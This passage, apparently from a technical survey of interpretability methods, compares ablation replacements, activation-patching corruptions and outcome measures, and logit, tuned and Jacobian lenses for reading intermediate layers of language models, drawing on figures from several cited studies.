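The order of averaging can change a circuit's score substantially. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two sentences are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 2 and 2. Averaging the logit differences first gives 2 out of 2.5, or 80%. Calculating the percentages first gives 50% and 200%, which average to 125%. A sentence on which the full model barely prefers either name can produce a very large percentage, and Miller and colleagues found a few in the tens of thousands of percent. Averaging first limits the influence of such sentences but also hides them.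 Even the middle half of the sentences had scores that spanned as much as 50 percentage points, so a circuit that matches the model on average may match it badly on many individual sentences.

They found similar problems in two other circuits. The Python circuit completes the names of a function's arguments in its documentation, in a model with four attention layers and no MLPs. It did much better when they replaced edges with mean activations than with resampled ones. It also did badly when they kept only the token positions that its discoverers had specified, which suggests that the circuit performs important computation at other positions.

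The sports circuit comes from Pythia 2.8B, which recalls whether a famous athlete plays football, baseball or basketball. When Miller and colleagues replaced every component with its mean, the model scored about 33%, the same as guessing. Resampling the components from another prompt lowered the score to 0%, because that prompt always named an athlete from a different sport and so supplied a wrong answer as well as removing the right one. The circuit also scored 0% under resampling. This does not refute the researchers who found the circuit, because they only wanted to locate where the model recalls the fact.

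### Circuits with a known answer

Miller and colleagues also studied two models whose workings are known in advance. They used Tracr, a tool that compiles a short program into the weights of a tiny transformer. One model reports, at each position in a string, the proportion of characters so far that are the letter x, and the other reverses a sequence.

An earlier study tested three automatic discovery methods on these models, and none recovered the full circuit. In the x-counting model, the disputed edge runs from the input to the second layer's attention head, which uses it only to get each token's position. Positions are the same for every string, so resampling leaves this information intact and the edge appears unnecessary. Zero ablation destroys the information, and the model fails.

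The earlier study defined the true circuit by zero ablation, but its discovery methods used resampling or an approximation of it. Miller and colleagues redefined the true circuit by resampling and adapted two of the methods to work on edges instead of nodes. All three methods then recovered the circuits perfectly in both models.

The true circuit therefore depends on whether working out the positions is part of the task, which we can't determine from the prompts alone. The same problem affects trained models. If a new discovery method disagrees with a published circuit, the method may be wrong, or the published circuit may have been found with a different ablation. Miller and colleagues advise choosing the ablation to fit the research question. For indirect objects, zero ablation suits an analyst who wants to include the components that make the model predict that a name comes next, while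 mean ablation suits one who takes that prediction as given.

### Fitting the replacement

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, try to settle the choice of value by asking how well the model could have done on the task without the component. They divide the harm an ablation does into deletion, which removes information the model needed, and spoofing, which inserts information that misleads the later layers.

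Their example is a classifier with two possible inputs, in which one component carries all the information about which input is present. Without that information, a sensible model gives each label a probability of 0.5, and the resulting loss of about 0.69 measures the information the component carried. If the analyst instead inserts the component's value from the other input, the model becomes certain of the wrong label, and its infinite loss no longer measures that information.

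Optimal ablation reduces spoofing by fitting the replacement to the model:

$$a^* = \arg\min_a\; \mathbb{E}_x\, L\big(M_A(x, a),\, M(x)\big)$$

Here $M(x)$ is the full model's prediction, $M_A(x, a)$ is its prediction when component $A$ outputs $a$, and $L$ measures the difference between them, usually with KL divergence. The analyst starts with the mean and improves it by gradient descent.

A replacement that ignores the prompt can't have a lower expected loss than the best constant. If the replacement is random, its expected loss is the average of the expected losses of the constants it might take, which can't be lower than the smallest of them. This applies to zero ablation, mean ablation and random resampling. It doesn't apply to adding noise or using a value from an edited copy of the same prompt, because both can keep some information about the original.

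The mean is the best constant if the later computation is linear and the loss is the squared error. Otherwise it can be a poor choice. Suppose B is −2 or 2 equally often, and a later layer squares it. The result is always 4, so the sign of B makes no difference. Mean ablation sets B to 0, which changes the result to 0 and makes B look essential. Setting B to 2 leaves every output unchanged, so optimal ablation correctly shows that the model doesn't use the variation in B.

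For a single neuron, *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026) derives the best constant from a quadratic approximation of the loss:

$$c^* = \frac{\sum_s h_s A_s}{\sum_s h_s} - \frac{\sum_s g_s}{\sum_s h_s}$$

$A_s$ is the neuron's activation on example $s$, and $g_s$ and $h_s$ are the slope and curvature of the loss at that activation. The first term is a mean weighted toward examples where an error in the activation raises the loss more. If $A_s$ is 3 or 5 equally often and the curvature is three times as large at 5, this term is 4.5 instead of the unweighted 4. The second term is zero when the loss compares the model with its own original predictions, as KL divergence does in attribution patching, because the slope is then zero.

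### How much difference the fitted constant makes

Li and Janson measured the loss from ablating each head and MLP in GPT-2 small on the indirect object task. For the median component, the loss under optimal ablation was 33.0% of the loss under mean ablation, 17.7% of that under resampling and 11.1% of that under zero ablation. They define the rest of the loss under the other three methods as spoofing.

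They also compared each method's ranking of components with the ranking from a matched prompt in which only the names differed. The rank correlation was 0.907 for optimal ablation, 0.828 for resampling, 0.825 for mean ablation and 0.590 for zero ablation. So mean ablation and resampling exaggerated the losses but largely preserved the order of the components, while zero ablation changed it much more.

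For circuits of 1,000 edges on the same task, using optimal ablation outside the circuit gave a loss 62% lower than mean ablation and 88% lower than resampling. Optimal ablation also narrowed the gap between the circuit that Wang and colleagues had found by hand and the best automatically found circuits. With optimal ablation, the best automatic circuit of the same size had a loss only 29% lower than the manual one. With the other methods, the difference was 84–85%, even though the automatic circuits had fewer edges. Li and Janson count this in favour of optimal ablation, arguing that careful manual work probably found the important parts. The Tracr result weakens that argument, because the manual circuit was also found using particular ablations.

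In a third experiment, they looked for the layers in which GPT-2 XL recalls facts, such as that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris. The standard procedure adds noise to the words "Eiffel Tower", restores the original output of a few layers and measures how much of the lost probability of "Paris" returns. Restoring five neighbouring attention layers at the last token recovered at most 20.2% with noise, but restoring layers 30 to 34 recovered 42.6% when a fitted constant replaced the noise. Switching to the constant also lowered the average recovery for groups centred on layers 15 to 23, from 7.0% to 1.7%.

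The fitted constant therefore shows a sharper contrast between layers, although part of the higher peak results from how the constant was trained. Li and Janson trained the constant for each group of layers to minimize the probability still missing after the restoration, which tends to raise the recovery figure. The lower figures for the middle layers are better evidence, since the same training could have raised those too.

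### Objections to a fitted constant

Optimal ablation measures the best performance the model could reach without a component, which can differ from what the component does in the running model. In the opening example, the best constant for A under squared loss is 4, so A gets no credit for its steady contribution. An analyst explaining why the score is 7 rather than 3 needs to count that contribution.

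A constant can also do part of the task. If the correct answer to every test prompt is "Mary", a single fitted vector could write "Mary" to the output, and the head that normally finds the name would seem unnecessary. Varying the answers across prompts prevents this failure, but the constant can still supply any information the prompts share, such as that a name comes next.

Li and Janson acknowledge that fitting the constants may bring out mechanisms that the model did not already use for the task. They think this is unlikely for complex tasks, because keeping many spare mechanisms would waste the model's capacity. As a precaution, they fit one constant per component rather than one per edge, since separate constants might expand what the model can compute. They also note that some components may have no neutral value, if every possible output conveys something definite about the prompt.

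Fitting the constant also involves choices. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, fits its constants to the ordinary language-modelling loss on the task rather than to the full model's predictions. Li and Janson warn that an ablated model can beat the full model when the loss compares predictions with correct answers, so fitting could favour removing components that the full model uses. *MIB* trains for up to 1,000 steps and ends early if the loss on separate data stops improving. Li and Janson fitted a constant for each token position when ablating single components, but a single constant for all positions in their circuit experiments. "Optimal" therefore means the best constant for a particular loss, set of prompts and fitting procedure. An optimal constant is suited to testing whether a component's prompt-specific information matters, but a paper that uses one should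 describe how it was fitted.

### Conclusions that survived a change of replacement

In two studies from 2026, changing what replaced the ablated components did not change the conclusions. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) asked whether a task's circuit is specific to that task. They extracted circuits for six tasks, including addition and science questions, from five models with up to 4 billion parameters. They used two gradient-based methods, one with integrated gradients and one with relevance propagation, and built the circuits either from whole heads and MLPs or from individual neurons.

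The specificity gap is the accuracy a task loses when its own circuit is ablated, minus the average accuracy it loses when another task's circuit is ablated. The main experiments used zero ablation, and a second set replaced each ablated component's output with its mean over the target task's corrupted prompts.

| Parts of the circuit | Method of discovery | Gap under zero ablation | Gap under mean ablation |
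|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLPs | Integrated gradients | 0.7 points | 1.6 points |
| Heads and MLPs | Relevance propagation | 5.4 points | 6.9 points |
| Neurons | Integrated gradients | 29.4 points | 36.1 points |
| Neurons | Relevance propagation | 26.8 points | 30.7 points |

Under both ablations, neuron circuits are specific to their tasks, and circuits of heads and MLPs mostly aren't. The accuracy losses under the two ablations had a correlation of 0.97 for heads and MLPs, and of 0.86 and 0.80 for neurons. Some smaller results changed. For Llama 3.2 3B with integrated gradients, the gap for heads and MLPs went from −0.6 to 2.9 points, so its sign depends on the ablation, but it is small under both.

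Li and Subramani kept the circuits fixed and changed only the ablation used to test them, so they did not test whether discovery would have found the same circuits with another replacement. The discovery method greatly affected which components were in the circuit. For the same task, the two methods' circuits of heads and MLPs shared only 23% of their combined components, while circuits for two different tasks shared 56% when both came from integrated gradients.

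This finding was probably more stable than the 87% score for two reasons. Li and Subramani compared two losses under the same ablation, so any damage that the replacement does to both largely cancels. They also removed only the circuit, whereas the test of the indirect object circuit replaces everything outside that circuit, so many more small distortions can add up.

In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied the backup heads in the indirect object circuit. They removed the three main heads that copy the right name, but the logit difference fell only from 2.57 to 2.29 because the backups compensated. Ablating one head at a time tends to miss the backups, so Gong and colleagues rank each head by how much its ablation effect grows once the main heads are removed.

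They tested both rankings against the eight backup heads that Wang and colleagues documented. The score is the probability that a randomly chosen backup head ranks above a randomly chosen non-backup head, so a random ranking would score about 0.5.

| Ranking | Zero | Mean | Resample | Gaussian draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single ablation | 0.603 | 0.753 | 0.691 | 0.699 |
| Growth after removing the main heads | 0.941 | 0.974 | 0.961 | 0.963 |

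The new ranking scores at least 0.22 higher whichever replacement the analyst uses. Its scores vary by only 0.033 across replacements, while those of single ablation vary by 0.150, from not much better than chance to moderately useful. For the random replacements, Gong and colleagues drew one value per head and used it both before and after removing the main heads, so differences between draws could not be mistaken for growth.

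The ranking is less stable when the set of heads removed first changes. When Gong and colleagues removed other groups of three heads that did similar damage, the score fell to about 0.40. Even with the right three heads and zero ablation, only four of the eight backups ranked in the top eight, so the high score doesn't mean that the top-ranked heads are all backups.

Ahmad and colleagues argue that the "backup" components oppose the main signal all the time, rather than switching on when the main components fail, and that removing the signal releases this opposition. Seven of the ten heads they could test in the indirect object circuit fitted this description. A single ablation can't distinguish the two accounts because it compares only two states, and a switch and a gradual response can produce the same difference between them. Gong and colleagues found that the backups' response grew as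 they removed more of the main heads, but a set of switches with different thresholds could produce that too. Distinguishing the accounts requires ablating the same component at several intermediate strengths.

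## Choosing the corrupted prompt and the outcome measure in activation patching

Activation patching takes its replacement values from a run on a second prompt. The analyst has to decide what that prompt changes and how to score the result. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, tested how much these decisions affect the findings. In their running example, a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and the procedure takes three runs:

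1. Clean run: the analyst runs the model on the Eiffel Tower prompt and saves its activations.
2. Corrupted run: the analyst runs it on "The Colosseum is in", which should produce "Rome".
3. Patched run: the analyst runs the Colosseum prompt again, but overwrites one component's activation with the saved one from the clean run.

If the output of the patched run moves towards "Paris", the component carries information that separates the two landmarks. Repeating the patched run for every component shows where that information is.

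Three measures of the movement are common. Let $r$ be the clean answer, "Paris", and let $\text{LD}$ be the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome".

$$\text{Probability:}\quad P_{\text{patched}}(r) - P_{\text{corrupted}}(r)$$

$$\text{Normalised logit difference:}\quad \frac{\text{LD}_{\text{patched}} - \text{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}{\text{LD}_{\text{clean}} - \text{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

$$\text{KL divergence:}\quad D_{\text{KL}}(P_{\text{clean}} \,\|\, P_{\text{corrupted}}) - D_{\text{KL}}(P_{\text{clean}} \,\|\, P_{\text{patched}})$$

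The normalised logit difference is 0 if the patch has no effect and 1 if it fully restores the clean result. The KL measure compares predictions over the whole vocabulary and is positive when the patch brings them closer to the clean run's predictions.

### Noise or another prompt

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) reports the best-known patching result. It traced factual recall in GPT-2 XL by adding noise to the subject's tokens, such as "Space Needle", instead of using a second prompt. The noise had three times the standard deviation of the model's token vectors. Li and Janson later adapted this procedure.

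The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points across 1,000 facts. Restoring the residual stream at layer 15, at the subject's last token, recovered 8.7 points. Restoring MLP outputs at the same token recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLPs in the middle layers retrieve the facts.

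Zhang and Nanda repeated the experiment with token replacement, which swaps the subject for a similar one. They built 145 pairs of prompts with equal numbers of tokens, such as one about the Eiffel Tower and one about the Kinkakuji Temple in Kyoto, and restored five neighbouring MLP layers at a time. Noise produced a clear peak near layer 16, but the peak no longer stood out with token replacement, whether they measured probability or the logit difference. Across window sizes, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with replacement.

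Meng and colleagues reported that their results were robust to different noise settings, but all of those settings used noise, so the check could not have revealed this problem.

When Zhang and Nanda patched single MLP layers in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, replacement gave peaks up to four times as sharp as noise did for addition and subtraction. For multiplication, the two methods nearly matched. An analyst therefore can't correct for the corruption method by assuming that noise always exaggerates. Zhang and Nanda also do not call the noise results illusory.

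Several later studies also used noise but tested other models. *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024) reproduced the separation between MLPs and attention on average, but found it less stable than Meng and colleagues had suggested and absent for many individual facts. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, tested 17 models with up to 14 billion parameters. Early MLPs stood out in most GPT and LLaMA models, while in Qwen models early attention layers mattered as well, and in a small Qwen model they mattered more. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) found the early MLP site in all four of its models, with attention secondary in Qwen. These results extend the finding to newer models, but don't show whether it would hold in those models under token replacement.

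### Different heads for the same task

The choice of corruption also affects which attention heads an analyst finds. For indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, Zhang and Nanda corrupted only the second mention of the repeated name ("John" in the earlier example). They either replaced it with "Mary" or added noise to its vector, then restored one head at a time. They counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average. In the table, 9.9 means head 9 in layer 9, counting both from zero.

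| Corruption | Measure | Heads that seemed to help | Heads that seemed to hurt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement | Logit difference | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7, 11.10 |
| Replacement | Probability | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7 |
| Replacement | KL divergence | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7, 11.10 |
| Noise | Logit difference | 3.0, 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7, 11.10 |
| Noise | Probability | 3.0, 5.5, 7.9, 8.6 | 0.10, 10.7, 11.10 |
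| Noise | KL divergence | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6 | 0.10, 10.7, 11.10 |

Heads 5.5, 7.9, 8.6 and 10.7 appear in every row. Head 0.10 shows the clearest reversal. Wang and colleagues had found that it helps by detecting that "John" occurs twice, but it seemed to hurt performance when the prompt was corrupted with noise.

Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise puts the model off distribution, producing activations unlike any that occurred in training. Head 0.10 is in the first layer, so it receives the noisy vectors directly. On clean prompts it attends from the second "John" to the first, but this pattern largely disappeared with noise.

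The name movers, the heads that copy the right name to the output, gave 0.58 of their attention to that name on clean prompts. Replacement kept this pattern but switched the two names, whereas noise split the attention, with 0.26 on one name and 0.21 on the other. I find this evidence less persuasive, because a model that no longer represents which name is repeated might reasonably attend to both.

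Restoring the S-inhibition heads gives better evidence. These heads steer the name movers away from the repeated name, so restoring them should repair the name movers. It did when the prompt was corrupted by replacement, giving a normalised logit difference of 1.04. When the prompt was corrupted with noise, it gave only 0.49, which suggests that the noise had also damaged something else. Zhang and Nanda call their evidence tentative but recommend replacement whenever a suitable prompt exists.

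Results on two other tasks were mixed. One was to complete "The war lasted from year 1745 to 17" with a number above 45. With the logit difference as the measure, patching with either corruption identified five helpful heads, and three heads were in both sets. Patching with noise also identified three harmful heads that patching with replacement did not. The other was the Python documentation task from the previous section. Earlier researchers had found that heads 3.0 and 3.6 move the argument's name into place, and these heads appeared under both corruptions and all three measures.

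*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) compares two corruptions in a larger, 8-billion-parameter model. The model's developers had trained it to switch from English to French after a certain Latin phrase. Kulumba and colleagues corrupted the phrase with noise or with common English words, then restored the residual stream at the last token. Recovery differed between the two corruptions by no more than about 3 percentage points at layers 7, 15 and 31, but at layer 3 it was 1% with noise and 47% with common words.

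They conclude that their main claims hold under both corruptions, including that the signal reaches the last token mostly around layers 4 and 5. The 47% recovery at layer 3 makes that claim doubtful. They also warn that noise inflates recovery in early layers, but here noise lowered it. In 6 of 10 test cases, noise also made the model produce garbled text, such as repeated characters or fragments of code.

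### What the second prompt changes

Token replacement still requires the analyst to choose which tokens to replace. This choice matters because patching can only find components that respond to a difference between the two prompts. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of "The Colosseum is in". Patching from the same words in Italian will find where the model represents the language, while patching from "The Louvre is in" will find where it represents the landmark. Neither patch will find a component that responds only to the sentence being about a location, because all three prompts are about a location.

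They list several ways to corrupt a sentence of the form "John and Mary … John", where the answer is "Mary":

| Corrupted sentence | What it changes | What patching can locate |
|---|---|---|
| John and Alice … John | The answer's name | Where the model represents the name |
| John and Mary … Mary | Which name is repeated | The answer's name and its position |
| Mary and John … Mary | The order of the names and which is repeated | The answer's name, but not its position |
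| John and Mary … Alice | Whether any name is repeated | How the model detects the repetition |
| Alice and Bob … Charlie | Everything about the names | All the components that use them |

The choice of which words to corrupt changed Zhang and Nanda's results more than the choice between noise and replacement did. When they corrupted the second "John", every method missed at least two of the three name movers. When they instead corrupted the two earlier names, five of the six combinations of corruption and measure found all three name movers, but none found the S-inhibition heads. Each experiment found a different part of the circuit, so an analyst who ran only one could easily have mistaken that part for the whole circuit.

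Heimersheim and Nanda recommend small changes to the prompt for exploratory work, because such changes show more precisely what each component tracks. To confirm a complete circuit, they recommend prompts that vary everything the circuit is supposed to handle.

### What each measure can miss

A small example shows how the measures differ. Suppose the vocabulary has 1,000 words. In the clean run "Paris" has a logit of 10, "Rome" has 6, and all other words have 0. In the corrupted run the two cities swap logits. Four patches then score as follows:

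| Effect of the patch on the corrupted run | Change in probability of "Paris" | Normalised logit difference | KL measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raises "Paris" by 2 | +0.097 | 0.25 | 1.78 |
| Lowers "Paris" by 2 | −0.015 | −0.25 | −1.87 |
| Raises both cities by 2 | +0.001 | 0 | −0.05 |
| Sets every logit to 0 | −0.016 | 0.50 | −2.66 |

The first two patches have equal and opposite effects in logits, but the helpful one raises the probability of "Paris" more than six times as much as the other lowers it. That probability is only 0.017 in the corrupted run, so no patch can lower it by more than that.

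This explains why the probability measure missed head 11.10, which pushes the output away from the right name. After replacement, the right name had an average probability of 0.03. A harmful head had to lower that by 0.027, almost to zero, to be detected, but head 11.10 lowered it by only 0.022. With noise, the average was 0.13, and the probability measure detected the head. When Zhang and Nanda replaced all three names with unrelated ones, the probability fell to 0.0005. The probability measure then detected neither of the two harmful heads, while the logit difference could still detect them.

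Dividing by a small probability causes the opposite problem. An earlier study of arithmetic scored patches by the relative change in probability and found extremely sharp peaks. Zhang and Nanda reproduced these peaks and traced them to the corrupted run's tiny probabilities, which magnify differences between layers when used as the divisor.

The measure can also change where a fact seems to be located. In GPT-2 XL, Zhang and Nanda summed the effects of restoring MLPs at the subject's last token and divided by the sum at its middle tokens. With noise, the ratio was 1.74 for probability and 0.77 for the logit difference, so the last token had the larger effect only when they measured probability. With replacement, the ratios were 4.33 and 1.22, so the last token had the larger effect under both measures.

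Heimersheim and Nanda prefer the logit difference because components add to the residual stream, and so add roughly fixed amounts to the logits. Adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability from 27% to 73%, or from 0.1% to 0.7%, depending only on the starting probability. The logit difference also doesn't change when a component raises both answers' logits equally, as in the third row of the table.

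The last row of the table shows a weakness of the logit difference, which Heimersheim and Nanda also describe. A patch that destroys the model's predictions removes the model's preference for "Rome", so the patch appears to restore half of the clean result. The other two measures give it a negative score. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore recommend checking whether the correct answer's logit rose. They also count agreement between measures as stronger evidence than any single measure, and computing several takes little extra compute once the runs are done.

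Accuracy is a poor measure for exploration because it changes only when the model's top answer does. If five components each contribute a fifth of the effect needed to change that answer, accuracy changes only for the one that happens to cross the threshold, so that one appears to be responsible for the whole effect. Accuracy is better suited to confirming a circuit, where the analyst mainly wants to know whether the model can still do the task.

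### Restoring several layers together

Restoring a single layer often has a small effect, so researchers restore a window of neighbouring layers instead. Zhang and Nanda compared this with restoring each layer separately and adding up the effects over the same window. When they corrupted the prompt with noise and measured probability, the peak for single layers was fairly weak. Restoring three layers together produced a peak in the middle layers 1.40 times as high as the summed effects did. The ratio was 1.75 for five layers and 1.59 for ten.

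Part of this gap can come from the measure. Suppose "Paris" has a probability of 1%, and restoring each of five layers independently adds 1 to its logit. Restoring one layer raises the probability by 1.7 percentage points, so the five separate effects add up to about 8 points. Restoring all five together raises it by 59 points. Measuring probability therefore makes the window look far more important than the five separate effects combined, even though the layers don't interact.

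The measure is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because windows typically gave peaks at least 20% higher across combinations of measure, corruption and window size. Zhang and Nanda suggest that restoring a whole window may also stop corrupted information from passing through it, or that the layers may do something together that none of them can do alone. They advise patching single layers first and using windows only when those effects are small. A peak from a window supports a claim about the group of layers, not about the layer at its centre.

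### Restoring against corrupting

The three-run procedure above copies a clean activation into a corrupted run. An analyst can also copy a corrupted activation into a clean run, as in resample ablation. The two directions can give different results. Heimersheim and Nanda explain why using a circuit in which components A and B feed component C, which drives the output.

| Circuit | Restore only A in the corrupted run | Corrupt only A in the clean run |
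|---|---|---|
| C needs both A and B (AND) | No effect, because B is still corrupted | The output fails |
| C needs either A or B (OR) | The output recovers | No effect, because B still works |

The same holds for B. Restoring therefore misses both inputs of the AND circuit, and corrupting misses both inputs of the OR circuit. Restoring a component tests whether it is sufficient to bring the behaviour back, while corrupting it tests whether it is necessary.

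Restoring components one at a time can also miss the earlier ones. Suppose a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" by using a head that copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace" and a later neuron that activates on the combination. Restoring the neuron's clean output alone brings "Prize" back, because that output already reflects the head's contribution. Restoring the head alone does nothing, because "Peace" is still corrupted. Corrupting components in a clean run would find both, because corrupting either one breaks the answer.

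Backup heads behave like an OR circuit. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves a general version of this for a simplified model. If several components each carry enough information to flip a decision, patching any one of them flips it, but removing any one may change nothing. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) criticises researchers who show that a set of components is sufficient and then call it "the mechanism", since another set may be sufficient too. The paper supports testing both directions in practice.

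In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) used both corrupting and restoring to classify the connections in GPT-2 small. They labelled a connection AND if only corrupting found it, OR if only restoring found it, and additive if both did. They then removed one or two connections into the same component. Removing one AND connection did about as much damage as removing two. Removing one OR connection did little damage, and removing a second additive connection increased the damage. In the indirect object task, the OR connections into a component came almost entirely from heads with the same function, as expected if those heads back each other up.

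They also searched for circuits on three tasks using both directions at once. Removing these circuits damaged the model more than removing circuits of the same size found by corrupting alone, which suggests that the combined search missed fewer backups. The two kinds of circuit performed about equally well when they kept only the circuit, so checking only whether a circuit can do the task would not reveal the missing backups.

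The labels also depend on how many connections the analyst keeps from each direction. If more are kept from one direction than from the other, some additive connections will look like AND or OR. Chen, Yang and colleagues kept equal numbers, which gave acceptable agreement in their tests.

In one study of factual recall, changing the intervention reversed the conclusion. Choe and colleagues found that restoring early attention layers had a large effect in a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters. They then restored the residual stream but held selected layers at their corrupted outputs. Holding the attention layers removed only 8% of the effect, while holding the MLP layers removed 84%. The first test therefore points to attention and the second to the MLPs. Choe and colleagues think information reached the output by other routes when they blocked attention. Zeroing five consecutive attention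 layers reduced the number of relevant words among the model's top predictions, which is consistent with their explanation, but this test also changed the replacement value and the outcome measure.

### Patching two components at once

Both directions can mislead when the analyst measures components singly and then combines the results. If a head adds 0.5 to the logit difference in a clean run, it may add a different amount once another head has changed. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, propose a direct check:

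$$T = Y(u, v) - Y(u, 0) - Y(0, v) + Y(0, 0)$$

$Y(u, v)$ is the outcome when the first component outputs $u$ and the second outputs $v$, and 0 stands for a component's clean output. $T$ is zero if the two effects add up. If the outcome is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and both inputs are corrupted, $T$ is $0 - 0 - 0 + 1 = 1$ for the AND circuit and $0 - 1 - 1 + 1 = -1$ for the OR circuit.

Kadu and colleagues applied the check to S-inhibition heads and name movers in GPT-2 small. In a typical run, $T$, averaged over the combinations tested, was 2.62% of the name mover's usual effect, although the largest single deviation was typically 17.4%. A replication on 24 new prompts met both limits on size that they had set in advance. An analyst can therefore reuse a name mover's measured effect here with little error. But they fixed the name mover's output in each test, so the result doesn't show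 how the S-inhibition heads change that output.

They also compared single and joint patching in 185 runs on GPT-2 small, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B. For each run, they worked out an interaction that single patches would barely register. In 171 runs, patching both components together would have made that interaction more than ten times as visible, in mean square. The comparison measures what each experiment could detect and doesn't establish that the models contain such interactions.

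The comparison between single and joint patching depended on the strength of the patches. Kadu and colleagues first varied the single patches from half a step short of the clean activation to half a step beyond the replacement, but used only the full replacement for the joint patches. In 105 of the 185 runs, joint patching seemed worse than single patching at detecting some interaction. When they used the same range of strengths for both, the number fell to 9.

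## Choosing and fitting a lens on intermediate layers

A lens shows what the residual stream holds at an intermediate layer by scoring every token in the vocabulary from the activation there. Activation patching can show that the layer matters for an answer, but not what the stream holds. For example, if a model answers "red" when asked for the colour of the fourth planet from the Sun, a lens might give "Mars" as the top token halfway through the network. Researchers mainly use three lenses, which can give different top tokens for the same activation.

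### Three lenses and how to fit them

All three end with the model's own output step, which normalises the residual stream and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix $W_U$. They differ in what they do to the activation $h_\ell$ at layer $\ell$ before this step.

| Lens | Scores | What the analyst fits |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | $W_U\,\text{norm}(h_\ell)$ | Nothing |
| Tuned lens | $W_U\,\text{norm}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)$ | A matrix and a bias vector for each layer, trained to match the final output |
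| Jacobian lens | $W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)$ | A matrix for each layer, averaged from the model's gradients |

The logit lens is the zeroth-order expansion described earlier. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) points out that this amounts to replacing everything the later layers add with zero. The logit lens therefore shares the weakness of zero ablation: it leaves out even the part of the later layers' contribution that is the same on every prompt.

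The tuned lens, which Belrose and colleagues propose instead, replaces the zero with a learned constant $b_\ell$. It also applies a matrix $A_\ell$, because different layers can store the same feature along different directions. The analyst trains both to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}\left[D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_{\text{final}} \,\|\, p_{\text{lens}}\big)\right]$$

where $p_{\text{final}}$ is the model's prediction and $p_{\text{lens}}$ is the lens's. Belrose and colleagues started from the logit lens, with $A_\ell$ as the identity matrix and no bias. They trained for 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each, where possible on held-out text from the model's own pretraining data. The only target is the final prediction, so the training gives the lens no reason to show an intermediate step such as "Mars".

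Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced the Jacobian lens. It estimates which words an activation makes the model more likely to produce, either immediately or later in the text:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_L(t')}{\partial h_\ell(t)}\right]$$

Here $h_\ell(t)$ is the activation at position $t$, and $h_L(t')$ is the final stream at the same position or a later one. The average is over positions and prompts. Fitting takes three steps:

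1. The analyst runs the model on a prompt and saves the residual stream at every layer and position.
2. For each coordinate of the final stream, a backward pass measures how much a small change at layer $\ell$ would move it.
3. The analyst averages these slopes over positions and then over prompts. Gurnee and colleagues used 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens.

Setting $J_\ell$ to the identity matrix gives the logit lens again.

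The tuned lens and the Jacobian lens are both linear maps, but they can disagree because the first predicts the output while the second measures how small changes in the stream affect it. Suppose the stream holds "Mars" at a strength of 0 or 1, and the later layers keep it and add 2 units of "red" whenever the strength is above 0.5. When "Mars" is at 1, the final scores are 1 for "Mars" and 2 for "red". A tuned lens can learn this relationship exactly, so it gives "red" as the top token before the model has computed it. The Jacobian lens gives "Mars" a score of 1 and "red" a score of 0, because a small change around 0 or 1 never crosses the threshold.

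The Jacobian lens is right if the analyst wants to know what the stream holds at that layer. However, "Mars" does cause "red" in this example, and the slope misses this effect, just as attribution patching missed the saturated attention head.

### When the bias decides the readout

The tuned lens's bias can determine the top token by itself. This can happen, for example, with a vocabulary of two tokens, an unembedding that leaves vectors unchanged, no normalisation, $A_\ell$ equal to the identity, and a bias of (0, 3).

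| State | Logit lens scores | Top token | Tuned lens scores | Top token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 | (1, 3) | 2 |
| (2, 0.5) | (2, 0.5) | 1 | (2, 3.5) | 2 |
| (5, 1) | (5, 1) | 1 | (5, 4) | 1 |

The tuned lens gives token 2 for the first two states, although both score higher on token 1 before the bias is added. A state's score for token 1 must be more than 3 higher than its score for token 2 for the tuned lens to give token 1. If the later layers add (0, 3) on every prompt, the tuned lens predicts the output perfectly, but its top token for the first two states comes from the bias. The Jacobian lens would agree with the logit lens here, because adding a constant doesn't change the Jacobian.

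Gurnee and colleagues found the same thing in Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic language model. In roughly the first third of its layers, the tuned lens predicted the output better than the logit lens. When they removed the bias, the difference between the two lenses' readouts fell to nearly zero. The matrix had almost no effect at those depths, so the tuned lens's advantage came almost entirely from the bias, which is the same for every prompt.

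Anyone who uses a tuned lens can repeat this check by comparing the top tokens with and without $b_\ell$. They can also apply the lens to activations from unrelated prompts. If "red" is also the top token for those prompts, its appearance on the question about Mars means little.

### The case against the logit lens

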